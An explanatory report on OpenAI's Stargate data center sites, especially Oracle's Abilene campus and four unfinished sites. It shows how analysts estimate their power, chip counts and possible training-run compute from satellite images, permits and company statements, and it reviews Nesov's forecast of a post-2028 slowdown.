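# Oracle's Stargate data centers in forecasts of AI training compute

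## Oracle's Stargate sites and why forecasters count them

Stargate is OpenAI's program for building very large AI data centers. OpenAI, the company behind ChatGPT, announced it in January 2025 with the Japanese investment company SoftBank, the cloud provider Oracle and other partners. Seven US sites carry the Stargate name, and Oracle owns, or is due to own, the AI chips at five of them. The oldest is in Abilene, Texas. In November 2026 it had more computing capacity than any other AI data center known to Epoch AI except SpaceXAI's Colossus 2 in Memphis. Epoch AI is a research group that tracks such sites through satellite images and permits.

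The sites interest forecasters because of the training runs they make possible. A training run, the computation that produces an AI model, can use many thousands of chips for weeks or months, and larger runs have generally produced more capable models. Knowing how many chips a lab will have in 2028 therefore helps forecasters predict what models it could train that year. Epoch AI has used chip counts at Abilene and elsewhere in this way. Vladimir Nesov, who writes on the online forum LessWrong, has also used the Stargate sites to estimate how large training runs can become and when.

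### Who does what at a site

At an Oracle site, a developer constructs the buildings and provides their power and cooling equipment. Oracle installs its own Nvidia servers and runs them as part of its cloud service, Oracle Cloud Infrastructure. OpenAI uses the computing power to train models and answer its customers' requests.

The table follows Epoch AI's *OpenAI Stargate* (2026), a survey of the seven sites. For the unfinished sites, it lists the likely owner of the chips, based on the partners' 2025 announcements.

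| Site | Developer | Owner of the chips | Status in 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Abilene, Texas | Crusoe | Oracle | Operating |
| Shackelford County, Texas | Vantage | Oracle | Under construction |
| Doña Ana County, New Mexico | STACK Infrastructure | Oracle | Under construction |
| Port Washington, Wisconsin | Vantage | Oracle | Under construction |
| Saline Township, Michigan | Related Digital | Oracle | Under construction |
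| Milam County, Texas | SB Energy, a SoftBank subsidiary | SoftBank | Under construction |
| Lordstown, Ohio | SoftBank and Foxconn | SoftBank | Under construction |

Lordstown is the odd one out: it is mainly a factory for servers and data center equipment, with a small data center attached.

Whoever owns the chips bears most of a data center's cost. *Introducing the Frontier Data Centers Hub* (Epoch AI, 2025) gives a typical price for an AI data center of $44 billion per gigawatt of server power, including $30 billion for IT hardware. OpenAI would find it hard to pay that much in advance. Discussing a parallel deal with Nvidia, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said the company prefers to pay as it goes because revenue comes in over the many months in which customers use the chips (Goldman, 2025, *OpenAI plans to build 5 giant U.S. ‘Stargate’ datacenters*).

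Oracle has to fund the servers at its Stargate sites, so its finances affect whether the chips arrive on time. In November 2026, after raising $20 billion, Oracle said it had all the funding its OpenAI contract needs (Dina 2026, *Oracle says its OpenAI contract is fully funded after its $20bn raise*). Outsiders also benefit from Oracle's role, because it answers to shareholders and has told them on earnings calls how many Abilene buildings it has handed over to OpenAI.

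### The commitments, in order

Companies state the size of these projects in gigawatts (GW) of electric power. One gigawatt, or 1,000 megawatts (MW), would supply around a million US homes. The figure can refer to IT power, which is available to the servers and network equipment, or to facility power, which also covers cooling, lighting and losses. Companies often don't say which they mean. Facility power is usually 1.2 to 1.4 times IT power, sometimes a little more in a hot climate. Epoch AI estimates that Abilene has 824 MW of IT power and about 1.2 GW of facility power, so one accurate report on the campus can give a figure almost 50% higher than another. Both figures are capacities, and large AI data centers typically use 60 to 80% of their capacity on average.

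OpenAI's *Announcing The Stargate Project* (January 21, 2025) described Stargate as a new company that intended to invest $500 billion over four years in US data centers for OpenAI, starting with $100 billion immediately. SoftBank took financial responsibility and OpenAI took operational responsibility. The announcement gave no figure in gigawatts, but OpenAI's later posts describe the January commitment as 10 GW by 2029.

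The first large contract came in July. OpenAI's *Stargate advances with 4.5 GW partnership with Oracle* (2025) announced 4.5 GW in addition to the Abilene project, bringing the total under development to over 5 GW, with room for more than 2 million chips. By then OpenAI had begun using "Stargate" to mean its whole "AI infrastructure platform", including its partnerships with Oracle, SoftBank and the cloud company CoreWeave. According to heise online's *OpenAI, Oracle and Meta in the race for the largest gigawatt supercomputers*, the January joint venture had reportedly signed no contracts, and Oracle and OpenAI were building without SoftBank.

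In September 2025, OpenAI, Oracle and SoftBank named five more sites (OpenAI, 2025). Three were Oracle's, in Shackelford County, Doña Ana County and a Midwestern location later identified as Port Washington. These three sites and a possible 600 MW expansion near Abilene could together deliver over 5.5 GW. SoftBank's two sites, in Lordstown and Milam County, could reach 1.5 GW within 18 months. OpenAI valued its July agreement with Oracle at more than $300 billion over five years.

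These numbers overlap with July's, so adding them together would count some capacity twice. The partners put all of Stargate, including Abilene and the CoreWeave projects, at nearly 7 GW. That total is possible only if most of the 5.5 GW at the Oracle sites is the same capacity as the 4.5 GW in the July deal. Saline Township, the last of the seven, followed on October 30, and Converge Digest's *Stargate Michigan* (2025) places it under the July deal too.

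By April 2026, OpenAI had passed its goal of securing 10 GW, according to its *Building the compute infrastructure for the Intelligence Age* (2026), with more than 3 GW added in the previous 90 days. Very little of the 10 GW was running. Epoch AI estimated that the seven sites had 0.3 GW of facility power in operation that month, all of it at Abilene.

Oracle is not part of the largest deal so far. In August 2026 OpenAI (2026) announced a 20-year lease on a campus on and around a former uranium enrichment plant in Pike County, Ohio. SB Energy will build, own and operate the campus. The lease covers about 8 GW of IT power, more than Epoch AI projects for all five Oracle sites combined. SB Energy expects to have the first 800 MW ready in 2028 and to keep building through 2032. Nvidia will invest $1.5 billion in SB Energy and provide credit support for the first 4.25 GW.

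Press reports, such as Deutscher (2026), *OpenAI leases 10-gigawatt AI data center campus from SoftBank’s SB Energy*, describe the campus OpenAI is leasing from SB Energy as 10 GW. That matches the plan the Department of Energy (2026) described in March, under which SoftBank and SB Energy would build 10 GW of power generation for 10 GW of data centers. The 8 GW and 10 GW figures are consistent if 8 GW is the IT power and 10 GW is the facility power, which would be 1.25 times as large. Forecasts of OpenAI's computing after 2028 that count only the Oracle sites will be too low because they leave out this campus.

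### From announced to operating

Much of the confusion about Stargate comes from counting announced capacity as if it were already powering chips. Sorting capacity by how far along it is helps avoid this.

Companies can easily withdraw announced capacity. For example, the 600 MW expansion near Abilene was a "potential" project in September 2025, and OpenAI later dropped its plans to expand there.

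A contract binds the parties, within limits. OpenAI will pay for the Pike County campus only as SB Energy completes it, and the project still depends on permits, environmental reviews, financing and new power plants. Oracle's contracts have run into trouble of this sort already. In September 2026, as Wheatley (2026), in *Oracle issues 'force majeure' notice to developer of New Mexico data center*, reported, Oracle sent the developer at Doña Ana County a formal notice over delays in the energy supply. (A force majeure notice invokes events outside a party's control that get in the way of a contract.)

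Once construction starts, anyone with a satellite image can check on it, and the companies have already spent significant money on the site. Capacity counts as operating only when the building has power and cooling, the servers are in place and OpenAI can use them, which may be months after the developer finishes the building.

Epoch AI's database has a page for each of Oracle's five Stargate sites. *OpenAI Stargate Abilene* lists 824 MW of IT power as operating on November 1, 2026, although for the last two of the eight buildings this is an estimate that Oracle has not confirmed. The other four pages, *OpenAI Stargate Shackelford*, *OpenAI Stargate New Mexico*, *OpenAI Stargate Wisconsin* and *OpenAI Stargate Michigan*, project about 5 GW more in total, at a capital cost of roughly $190 billion. None of that capacity was running when Epoch AI last updated the pages. So about 14% of the planned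 IT power at Oracle's sites is in use, and the rest is still under construction, with work ranging from grading and foundations to steel.

### Why start from buildings

Leading AI labs rarely publish how much computation they used for past training runs, which makes it hard to forecast future runs by extending the trend. Data centers are harder to hide. One the size of Oracle's Stargate sites needs rows of chillers to keep its servers from overheating, and these sit outdoors where satellites can photograph them. Developers also have to file for air permits, building permits and grid connections, and those filings often contain floor plans and completion dates.

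Data centers are also slow to build, which helps forecasters. Among the sites Epoch AI tracked in 2025, the time from the start of construction to 1 GW of facility power ranged from 1 to 3.6 years, with the low end based on xAI's own projection for Colossus 2. Epoch AI's *OpenAI Stargate Milam* gives a median of 2 to 2.5 years from land clearing. In Shackelford County, crews began clearing land in August 2025 for a campus that Epoch AI expects to be complete in late 2028. The clearing gives forecasters about three years' notice of computing capacity that OpenAI might use, without relying on what OpenAI discloses.

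The method has gaps. In November 2025 Epoch AI's database covered 13 sites, which held about 15% of the AI computing that chipmakers had delivered worldwide. A year later it covered 99, but it can still miss smaller or rented facilities. OpenAI also gets computing from Microsoft and CoreWeave, so a count of the Stargate sites gives only a minimum for its total. Oracle's sites are unusually good evidence because they are large and have one known user. At a campus where Google or Microsoft serves thousands of cloud customers, an outsider can count the chips without knowing who uses them.

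### From power to computation

Converting megawatts to the size of a training run requires a few more units. The example of one chip running for one day shows how they work.

Analysts often measure computing capacity in H100-equivalents. One H100-equivalent is the capacity of one Nvidia H100 chip, measured by peak 8-bit operations per second. Each building at Abilene holds about 50,000 of Nvidia's newer Blackwell chips, which Epoch AI counts as 127,000 H100-equivalents, or about 2.5 per chip. A GB200 is two Blackwell chips (B200s) joined to a processor, but many reports use the name for a single B200. A reader who takes "50,000 GB200s" literally will therefore count twice as many chips as the building has.

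FLOP (floating-point operations) is a count of arithmetic steps such as additions and multiplications, and FLOP/s is the number a chip performs per second. An H100 has a peak of about 2×10¹⁵ 8-bit FLOP/s. At that rate, it would perform about 1.7×10²⁰ FLOP in a day (86,400 seconds).

Precision is the number of bits the chip uses to store each number. Shorter numbers are less exact, but the same chip performs about twice as many 8-bit operations per second as 16-bit ones. If the training run uses 16-bit numbers, the day's total falls to about 8.6×10¹⁹ FLOP.

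Utilization is the share of peak speed that a training run achieves. Chips spend part of their time waiting for data from memory or from one another, so forecasters often assume 30 to 40%. At 40%, the H100 completes about 3.4×10¹⁹ FLOP in a day, a fifth of the total calculated from its 8-bit peak speed. Two forecasters who agree on the number and type of chips at Abilene can still differ by a factor of two or more in their estimates of the training run's compute, if they assume different precision and utilization.

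### Three links between a site and a forecast

An argument from a Stargate data center to a claim about AI progress depends on three steps, and any of them can be wrong even if the other two are right.

One inference analysts have to make is how many chips are running at a site and when the next ones will start, based on roofs, chillers, permits and company statements. Mistakes here tend to surface within months, because Oracle discloses the facts or a new satellite image shows them.

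It is harder to check how many of the chips a single training run uses. OpenAI has said that it trained GPT-5.5 at Abilene, but it could divide the site among several smaller runs or use much of it to serve ChatGPT users. Altman said at Abilene in September 2025 that even the finished campus would not be enough to meet demand for ChatGPT. OpenAI could also join several sites into one training system, meaning the set of chips that work together on a single run. The largest run could then exceed what any one campus can support.

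The last step is to estimate what a model can do from the training run that produced it. Better algorithms and data can make a model more capable at the same number of FLOP, and the gain in ability from a tenfold larger run is unknown. Satellite images can't help with this step, so the evidence has to come from the models that OpenAI has trained on these chips.

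## What satellite images, permits and company statements show about the sites

Epoch AI bases its estimate of 824 MW of IT power at Abilene on satellite images, documents the builders had to file in Texas, and public statements by Oracle and Crusoe. These sources agree well on the size of the site. Dates have been harder to estimate, and the last buildings have come into use months later than first estimated from the images.

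### From chillers to chips

According to Epoch AI's *Methodology*, sites are usually easy to find because companies announce their projects and newspapers or social media posts reveal others. If Epoch's analysts know only the county, they search free, low-resolution satellite images for newly cleared land, then buy sharper ones. Unlike a warehouse, an AI data center has cooling equipment outside the building, rows of backup generators and a substation. By December 2026, Epoch's database covered an estimated 46% of the world's AI computing capacity, though the true share could be between 30% and 79%.

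The next step is to count the cooling equipment. Servers turn their electricity into heat, so a developer has to match the cooling to the IT power. At Abilene the equipment consists of rows of air-cooled chillers with 24 fans each. From the specifications of hundreds of cooling products, Epoch AI's analysts worked out how much heat a unit can remove, given its type, its size and the number and diameter of its fans. They then apply two formulas:

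IT power = capacity per cooling unit × number of units ÷ cooling overhead

Facility power = IT power × peak PUE

The cooling overhead accounts for heat from power supplies and lighting. Peak power usage effectiveness (PUE), the ratio of facility power to IT power at full capacity, is assumed by default to be 1.2 for companies such as Google and Amazon and 1.4 for others.

In the two cases where the analysts could learn the true cooling capacity, the model's estimate was almost exactly right. At one of them, a Google site in Omaha, it was 210.5 MW for seven cooling towers, which matches the water flow in a permit. Where the analysts had only another estimate for comparison, the model's figure was between 77% and 118% of it. These results somewhat overstate the model's accuracy, because the analysts had tuned it on the same reference data after finding larger errors. Misidentifying equipment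 can also cause a large error. When the analysts mistook the condensers at Microsoft's Fairwater site in Wisconsin for cooling towers, they got 1.5 GW, which was unrealistic for a building of that size.

Epoch AI expects 80% of its IT power estimates to fall within a factor of 1.4 of the true value. For a site it estimates at 824 MW, that means a range of about 590 to 1,150 MW.

If the number of chips is public, the analysts can calculate IT power without looking at the chillers:

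IT power = number of chips × server power per chip × IT overhead

The IT overhead, 1.14, covers equipment other than the AI servers. Epoch AI trusts this method more but rarely has the chip count it needs. For most sites it works backwards, inferring the type of chip from what the owner was buying about three months earlier and dividing the IT power by the power that each chip needs, including its share of the server and other equipment. The last formula converts chips to H100-equivalents:

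H100-equivalents = number of chips × peak 8-bit FLOP/s per chip ÷ 1.979×10¹⁵

The divisor is the peak speed of one H100.

### Abilene in numbers

Abilene is one of the few sites with a public chip count. Crusoe disclosed that each building holds 50,000 Blackwell chips and has 103 MW of IT power. These figures are consistent, because they imply 2.06 kW per chip, or about 1.8 kW after removing the 14% overhead, which is about what an Nvidia Blackwell server draws per chip. A B200 has a peak of slightly over 5×10¹⁵ 8-bit FLOP/s, so 50,000 of them equal about 127,000 H100s.

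Facility power is less certain. Epoch AI's six estimates, some based on reported capacities and others on its cooling and chip models, ranged from 139 to 190 MW per building. It chose 147 MW as the most trustworthy, which puts the total for eight buildings at about 1.2 GW. The highest estimate would put it at 1.5 GW.

Together, the eight buildings have room for 400,000 chips, with 824 MW of IT power and 1.02 million H100-equivalents. Abilene ranks third by IT power in Epoch AI's *Largest AI data centers ranked by power capacity, 2026* (2026), behind Colossus 2 and the 1,037 MW campus that Amazon built for Anthropic in New Carlisle, Indiana.

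The capital cost of $31.2 billion is the IT power multiplied by a standard $38 billion per gigawatt, so it adds no independent evidence about the site. Epoch AI has lowered that rate from $44 billion since 2025. The rate includes $12 billion for land, buildings and utilities, which may be too little here. Crusoe's chief executive told Stanford students that the company's data centers cost $19.2 billion per gigawatt, including gas plants but not chips, according to *OpenAI's Stargate Data Centers Are Taking Longer and Costing More* by Cleanview, a company that tracks data centers and their power plants. If he meant gigawatts of IT power, Abilene cost about $6 billion more than the estimate.

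### Counting chips twice

Reports on Abilene can differ by a factor of two because many use "GB200", a product containing two B200 chips, to mean a single B200. Nvidia's NVL72 server holds 36 GB200s, or 72 B200s. Epoch AI has found that industry sources who write "50,000 GB200 NVL72 chips" usually mean 50,000 B200s. Its own page on Abilene uses the same shorthand, listing "50,000 GB200s" in Building 1 but giving the building's computing capacity as that of 50,000 B200s. If "GB200" were read literally, the campus would have 800,000 chips, equivalent to over 2 million H100s.

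The power figures rule out a building with 100,000 B200s. It would need about 206 MW of IT power, which is twice what Crusoe reported and more than the highest of the six estimates for facility power.

Oracle's deliveries also support the lower count. On an earnings call on September 10, 2026, Clay Magouyrk, one of Oracle's two chief executives, said Oracle had delivered 131,000 chips to Abilene from June to August (quoted in Constellation Research's *Oracle Q1 strong and so is capital expenditures*). He said this was 1.9 times as many as in the previous quarter, which implies about 69,000 from March to May and about 200,000 over the six months. Oracle completed four buildings in that time, so each received about 50,000 chips.

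Nvidia's data sheets can lead to another twofold error. They normally give a chip's speed "with sparsity", a technique that doubles the figure by skipping some of the arithmetic. Epoch AI halves the listed speed because, as far as it knows, most large training runs don't use sparsity.

### When the buildings started work

The table gives Epoch AI's current timeline for Abilene. The power and computing figures are running totals.

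| Buildings | Estimated start | IT power | H100-equivalents | Main evidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | September 26, 2025 | 103 MW | 127,000 | Crusoe's announcement, satellite image |
| 2 | December 24, 2025 | 206 MW | 255,000 | State building filing, satellite images |
| 3 and 4 | May 23, 2026 | 412 MW | 509,000 | Oracle's April post, plus one month |
| 5 and 6 | September 10, 2026 | 618 MW | 764,000 | Oracle's earnings call |
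| 7 and 8 | November 1, 2026 | 824 MW | 1,019,000 | Comparison with Building 3 |

In November 2025, Epoch AI expected the campus to pass 1 GW of facility power in July 2026, which would take seven buildings at 147 MW each. Oracle had delivered only six by September 10, so the forecast was at least six weeks too early. If the last two buildings started on November 1, it was three to four months too early.

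Epoch AI made a larger error about Abilene on April 17, 2026, when it reported that four buildings, with 0.6 GW of facility power, were operating. Buildings 3 and 4 had looked complete in a satellite image from March 24. Five days after the report, Oracle posted that 200 MW was operational at the site, which is the IT power of two buildings. Epoch AI halved its figure to 0.3 GW and, according to its *Changelog*, moved the expected start of Buildings 7 and 8 from July to November. The March image showed fewer cars beside Buildings 3 and 4 than beside the two working buildings, which was a clue that Buildings 3 and 4 were not yet operating.

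Even the revised date for Buildings 3 and 4 may be slightly early. If each building takes 50,000 chips, Oracle's figures suggest that about 31,000 of the pair's 100,000 chips arrived after the end of May. Cleanview also cites a June press release from Crusoe as evidence that the buildings were not yet online.

The estimated start date for the last two buildings depends on when Building 3 started. In March 2026, Building 8 looked roughly as Building 3 had in a September 2025 image. Epoch AI assumed that Building 3 started in April, seven months after that image, and so expected Building 8 to start in October. But its timeline now has Building 3 starting on May 23, about eight months after the image, and the same gap would put Building 8 in late November. If Building 3 started in June, Building 8 could slip to December. Oracle gave no date for either of the last two buildings on its September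 call. The firm figure for Abilene is therefore 618 MW, and the full 824 MW will likely be running by the end of the year, if it isn't already.

Cleanview gives a more critical account of the delays at Abilene. Crusoe built the first two buildings in about 12 months, the fastest time Cleanview has measured, but the next two missed the March 2026 date in their building permits. During the first winter, power and cooling problems took the site offline for days at a time, according to reporting by The Information that Cleanview cites. Amazon's campus in New Carlisle, which started around the same time and uses grid power, passed 1 GW in March 2026. Cleanview says this is five times Abilene's capacity, but it may be comparing facility power with IT power, in which case the true ratio is closer to 3.4.

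Cleanview blames the delays at Abilene on OpenAI's decision to rely on on-site power plants. The winter outages give that some support, but the satellite images don't show that power held up the later buildings. By March 24 the gas plant looked complete, while Buildings 3 and 4 were still not in full operation. The whole campus will have taken about two and a half years from land clearing, which is normal for a site of this size, so it is late mainly compared with its own schedule.

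### The expansion that went to Microsoft

In March 2026, OpenAI dropped its plan to expand Abilene from 1.2 to 2.1 GW of facility power and chose to put the capacity at other sites. Epoch AI reported that Microsoft then partnered with Crusoe to use the adjacent 900 MW site. The possible 600 MW expansion that the partners named in 2025 may be the same project, since 600 MW of IT power would need about 860 MW of facility power at Abilene's ratio of facility to IT power.

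Forecasters now have to be careful about which buildings they count as part of the campus. New halls next to the original eight would look like growth in OpenAI's computing capacity, but their chips will serve Microsoft.

### Oracle's four unfinished sites

Epoch AI's projections for the other Oracle sites total 5,040 MW of IT power, about six times Abilene's.

| Site | IT power | H100-equivalents | Completion | Basis for the date |
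|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shackelford County, Texas | 1,400 MW | 3.6 million | November 2028 | State building filings plus six months |
| Doña Ana County, New Mexico | 1,750 MW | 5.1 million | End of 2028 | Stormwater permit plus one year |
| Port Washington, Wisconsin | 902 MW | 2.6 million | End of 2028 | Environmental analysis |
| Saline Township, Michigan | 988 MW | 2.9 million | End of 2028 | Utility's date for full power plus one year |

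The three dates at the end of 2028 are rough. For New Mexico, for instance, Epoch AI took the date in a stormwater permit and added a year to be conservative. Only Shackelford has a date for each building, starting with August 2027 for the first.

The computing figures also depend on chips that Oracle has yet to install. Together the four sites would have 14.2 million H100-equivalents, which is 14 times Abilene's total with six times the power. The extra computing per unit of power comes from newer chips. Epoch AI expects Shackelford to use Nvidia's Rubin generation, the successor to Blackwell. With the chips now at Abilene, the same power would support only about 6.2 million H100-equivalents. Oracle said in September that it would deliver its first Rubin systems to customers by the end of November, so the assumption is reasonable for sites that open in 2027 and 2028.

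Analysts disagree about how soon the first building at Shackelford will start operating. Holbrook and colleagues at SemiAnalysis, a research firm that sells its own data center forecasts, expected operations to begin "imminently" in September 2026 (Holbrook, Boswall and Eliahou Ontiveros (2026), in *What is So Hard About Behind-The-Meter Power For Datacenters?*). That is almost a year before Epoch AI's date. Part of the gap may exist because Epoch AI's date is for a fully operational building. Epoch AI also allows six months after construction, which looks long compared with Abilene, where Buildings 3 and 4 started two or three months after their planned completion.

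The site's power supply became more secure in November. Texas gave the energy company VoltaGrid a permit for 620 gas engines with 2,582 MW of capacity, according to Thomas's *Texas Clears the Way for OpenAI's 2.6 GW On-Site Gas Power Plant* (2026). VoltaGrid's previous permit allowed 709 MW, less than half of what the campus needs. That would have been enough for about the first three buildings, so the new permit matters most for the ones due in 2028. The permit also came before a change of government, in which the governor-elect, Gina Hinojosa, had promised to pause data center permits but said she couldn't stop projects that already had them.

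### Gas for New Mexico

The New Mexico campus, Project Jupiter, would be the largest of Oracle's Stargate sites if built as planned, but it has the least certain power supply. Oracle first planned to use gas turbines. State regulators objected that the emission limits in the applications were too close to the legal threshold to enforce, and in April 2026 Oracle switched to fuel cells with a capacity of up to 2.45 GW (Oracle, 2026). Fuel cells produce electricity from natural gas without burning it, so they emit far less pollution, but the site still needs a new 17-mile gas pipeline. The state land commissioner refused the route in March and again in July, according to The Next Web's *Pipeline for $165 Billion Oracle Data Center Delayed to Next Year* (2026).

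The most prominent warning came from SemiAnalysis in June, when Knuhtsen, Barkin and Eliahou Ontiveros (2026), in *Stop Saying Half of 2026 US Datacenter Capacity Is Canceled*, moved their estimate for first power from 2027 to 2029. Eight days earlier, Oracle had told investors to expect delivery in the first half of 2027. By September, SemiAnalysis was more optimistic. Holbrook and colleagues expected the first gas in April or May 2027 and full power in mid-2028, which would fit Epoch AI's completion date. But they doubted that the pipeline company could meet its target of February 1, 2027, because that would require faster federal approval than any comparable project had received.

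The New Mexico Supreme Court allowed Project Jupiter's air permit process to resume in September (Salas (2026), in *NM Supreme Court lifts stay on Project Jupiter permit*). In October the state's attorney general called the federal review of the pipeline "inadequate" (Bowling (2026), in *New Mexico AG challenges federal commission’s review*). A month later the developers and the state asked to postpone the air permit hearing. By then the campus had buildings but no power (Gentin (2026), in *State, developers ask to delay public hearing on Project Jupiter*). Oracle had said in July that the project was on schedule (Oladimeji (2026), in *New Mexico Rejects Gas Pipeline for Oracle's 2.5GW Project Jupiter Data Center*), but two months later it sent the developer the force majeure notice over the energy supply.

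The size of the campus is uncertain too. Epoch AI estimates 1.75 GW of IT power, which equals the 2.45 GW of fuel cells divided by 1.4, so it seems to expect the campus to use all the fuel cells at once. Holbrook and colleagues estimate 1.3 GW. The lower figure seems more plausible, because a campus without a grid connection needs spare generators. The Shackelford permit allows 1.84 MW of generation for every megawatt of IT power, and the same ratio in New Mexico would give about 1.33 GW of IT power. The two estimates differ by about 1.3 million H100-equivalents, which is more than all of Abilene.

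### What the evidence leaves out

All these figures describe capacity. A satellite image can show that a building has chillers and a substation, but not how much power its servers are drawing. Abilene would have looked the same from above on the winter days when it was offline. According to Epoch AI, some companies call a site operational when it first draws power and others when its computing clusters come online, so company statements don't reliably show how much of a site is in use either.

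Oracle's claim of 97.9% "GPU utilization" covers all of its AI customers and probably refers to the share of chips that they are renting. It doesn't mean that training runs at Abilene reach 97.9% of the chips' peak speed.

Learning what the chips are doing is harder still. The chillers look the same whether the servers are training a model or answering ChatGPT users. Drones with thermal cameras can help confirm that a building is running, but both kinds of work give off heat. Training makes power demand swing sharply, so someone with access to the power meters might be able to tell the two apart, but satellite photographs taken weeks or months apart can't capture those swings. At xAI's Colossus 1, demand jumped by 10 to 20 MW several times a second, according to Holbrook and colleagues.

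## How analysts turned chip counts into forecasts of training runs

Satellite images can't show whether OpenAI is training a model at Abilene, so forecasters work out how large a training run could be if it had the site to itself. The formula is short:

training compute = number of chips × peak FLOP/s per chip × utilization × seconds

The first two terms are fairly well known for Abilene. Epoch AI puts the combined peak of all its chips at 2.02×10²¹ 8-bit operations per second. The other two are guesses. Nesov usually assumes 40% utilization and a run of 3.5 months, or about 9.2 million seconds, which gives:

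2.02×10²¹ × 0.4 × 9.2×10⁶ ≈ 7.4×10²⁷ FLOP

Training in 16-bit numbers would halve that to about 3.7×10²⁷ FLOP. In early 2026, when only two of the eight buildings were working, the limits were a quarter as high, at about 1.9×10²⁷ FLOP in 8-bit and 0.9×10²⁷ in 16-bit.

Some analysts prefer to measure a data center's capacity by how many times it could train a past model. Lee (2025), in *Today's largest data center can do more than 20 GPT-4-scale training runs*, calculated that Microsoft's Fairwater site in Atlanta could do 23 GPT-4-sized training runs a month. Abilene now has about 2.75 times the capacity Fairwater Atlanta had then, so it could do about 63 a month. But these would be separate runs, and it is easier to do 63 small runs side by side than to get 400,000 chips working on one model.

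### How much the assumptions matter

The table changes one assumption at a time and leaves the rest of the calculation as above.

| Assumption | 8-bit training compute (10²⁷ FLOP) |
|---|---|
| Whole site, 40% utilization, 3.5 months | 7.4 |
| 30% utilization | 5.6 |
| 90-day run | 6.3 |
| 165-day run | 11.5 |
| 9-month run | 19.1 |
| Only the six buildings Oracle has confirmed | 5.6 |
| 40% of the site | 3.0 |

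Run length makes the biggest difference. The 90 and 165 days are Epoch AI's low and high estimates for GPT-4.5, the large model OpenAI released in early 2025. Nine months is about the longest run that makes economic sense, because a lab that waits can start with better chips and algorithms. Epoch AI found that the length of the largest runs has been growing by a factor of about 1.4 a year and will reach this limit around 2027, though it could be anywhere from 2025 to 2029. Longer runs have contributed about a third of the growth in training compute since 2018. Once runs stop getting longer, labs will need to add chips faster to keep training compute growing at the same pace.

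The 40% share comes from *Compute Forecast* (Dean, 2025), a supplement to the scenario *AI 2027*. Dean estimated that OpenAI used about 40% of its computing for training runs in 2024 and the rest for serving users, running experiments and producing training data. That was a company-wide average, and OpenAI could reserve a much larger share of a single site for training.

The lowest value for each assumption, combined with 16-bit numbers, gives 0.9×10²⁷ FLOP for Abilene's 400,000 chips. The highest values give 19×10²⁷ FLOP, about 20 times as much, so a forecast of what Abilene can train is of little use without its assumptions.

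### Nesov's slowdown forecast

Nesov's *Slowdown After 2028* (2025) uses this arithmetic to examine how long training runs can keep growing at their current rate. It compares the largest training systems at two-year intervals, measuring their compute in 16-bit operations.

| Year | Training system | Peak FLOP/s | Largest run |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2022 | 24,000 Nvidia A100s (GPT-4) | 7.2×10¹⁸ | 2×10²⁵ FLOP |
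| 2024 | 100,000 H100s | 1×10²⁰ | 3×10²⁶ FLOP |
| 2026 | 400,000 to 500,000 Blackwell chips at Abilene | 1.1×10²¹ | 4×10²⁷ FLOP |
| 2028 | A projected $140 billion system | 1.5×10²² | 5×10²⁸ FLOP |

From 2022 to 2026 the peak speed grows about 160-fold, or 3.55 times a year. Part of this growth comes from better chips, which have increased the computing a dollar buys by about 1.4 times a year, and the rest comes from higher spending. A system of 100,000 H100s cost $4 to 5 billion including the buildings, and Nesov expected Abilene to cost $22 to 28 billion, an increase of about 2.35 times a year. At that rate the 2028 system would cost $140 billion, which Nesov called "borderline plausible", and the 2030 system would cost $770 billion. Nesov thought no company could raise that much unless AI had become far more capable by then.

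When spending stops rising, growth falls to the 1.4 times a year that comes from cheaper computing. Training systems would have grown about 2,000-fold between 2022 and 2028, and the next 2,000-fold increase would take until about 2050. This forecast was conditional on AI going that long without a commercial or technical breakthrough, which Nesov didn't particularly expect but couldn't rule out.

The estimates in the Abilene row have proved fairly accurate. The site has 400,000 chips, which is at the bottom of Nesov's chip range, and Epoch AI estimates its cost at $31.2 billion, slightly above the top of Nesov's cost range.

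Nesov also doubted that there would be enough text for a run that used the whole site. Many recent models have a "mixture of experts" design, in which only a small part of the model processes each token (a word or piece of a word). This saves computation but requires more data. Nesov estimated that a very sparse model of this kind, trained with 4×10²⁷ FLOP, would ideally be trained on 400 trillion tokens. The largest disclosed datasets held about 40 trillion. A 2023 experiment found that training on the same data five times does little harm, but that would still provide only half of the ideal amount. The 2028 run would ideally use 1,400 trillion tokens, so a lab might well use the chips for something else, such as training on video.

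### Replies on chip margins and production

Most of the commenters who answered Nesov accepted that growth would slow and argued about how much. One pointed out that Nvidia's profit is a large part of a data center's cost, and that competition could cut the total by 30 to 60%. Nesov replied that prices can only fall this way once. Even a 60% cut would bring the second 2,000-fold increase forward by 2.8 years. A cut before 2029 would also speed up growth in this decade and make the later slowdown look sharper.

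Another commenter started from chip factories instead of budgets and multiplied three annual growth rates: computing power per unit of chip area (1.35 times), the area of AI chips produced (1.65 times) and the share of those chips used in one training run (1.5 times). The product is a little over 3.3 times a year, close to Nesov's figure. But AI chip production has been growing by taking up spare factory capacity, and once that runs out, it can grow only as fast as companies build new factories. The commenter expected growth of about 1.56 times a year after that.

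Nesov then moved the date of the second 2,000-fold increase from 2050 to 2045 to account for the largest companies getting richer over two decades. The new date implies growth of about 1.55 times a year, so the two methods give nearly the same rate. A third commenter worried that even this was too fast, because chipmakers would have less to spend on research once their sales stopped growing.

The more important uncertainty is whether spending will level off at all. That depends on how much customers will pay for AI, which chip counts don't measure.

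### When the chips arrived

Early in 2025, Nesov expected OpenAI to have a 400 to 600 MW training system with 200,000 to 300,000 B200 chips at Abilene by the end of the year. In a later comment, Nesov cut the estimate to 100,000 chips by summer 2025. That was the right number for the first two buildings, but several months too early. At the end of the year, the site had 100,000 chips and 206 MW of IT power. It reached 200,000 to 300,000 chips five to eight months later than Nesov first forecast.

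Nesov was right about how many chips the site would hold but expected them to arrive too early. If computing capacity grows 3.4 times a year, even a six-month delay cuts the amount available on a given date almost in half.

### Abilene and the AI 2027 scenario

*AI 2027*, published in April 2025, describes a fictional company called OpenBrain that automates AI research in 2027. Dean estimated its training runs from the top down, starting with all the AI chips in the world. For Agent-2, the model OpenBrain trains from April 2026 to March 2027, the calculation is:

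38 million H100-equivalents × 14% held by the leading company × 36% used for training ≈ 1.9 million H100-equivalents

That is almost twice what Abilene has now, and the run lasts about a year. Dean put the total at 2×10²⁸ FLOP in 16-bit precision, with the leading company's computing power growing by a factor of 3.4 each year.

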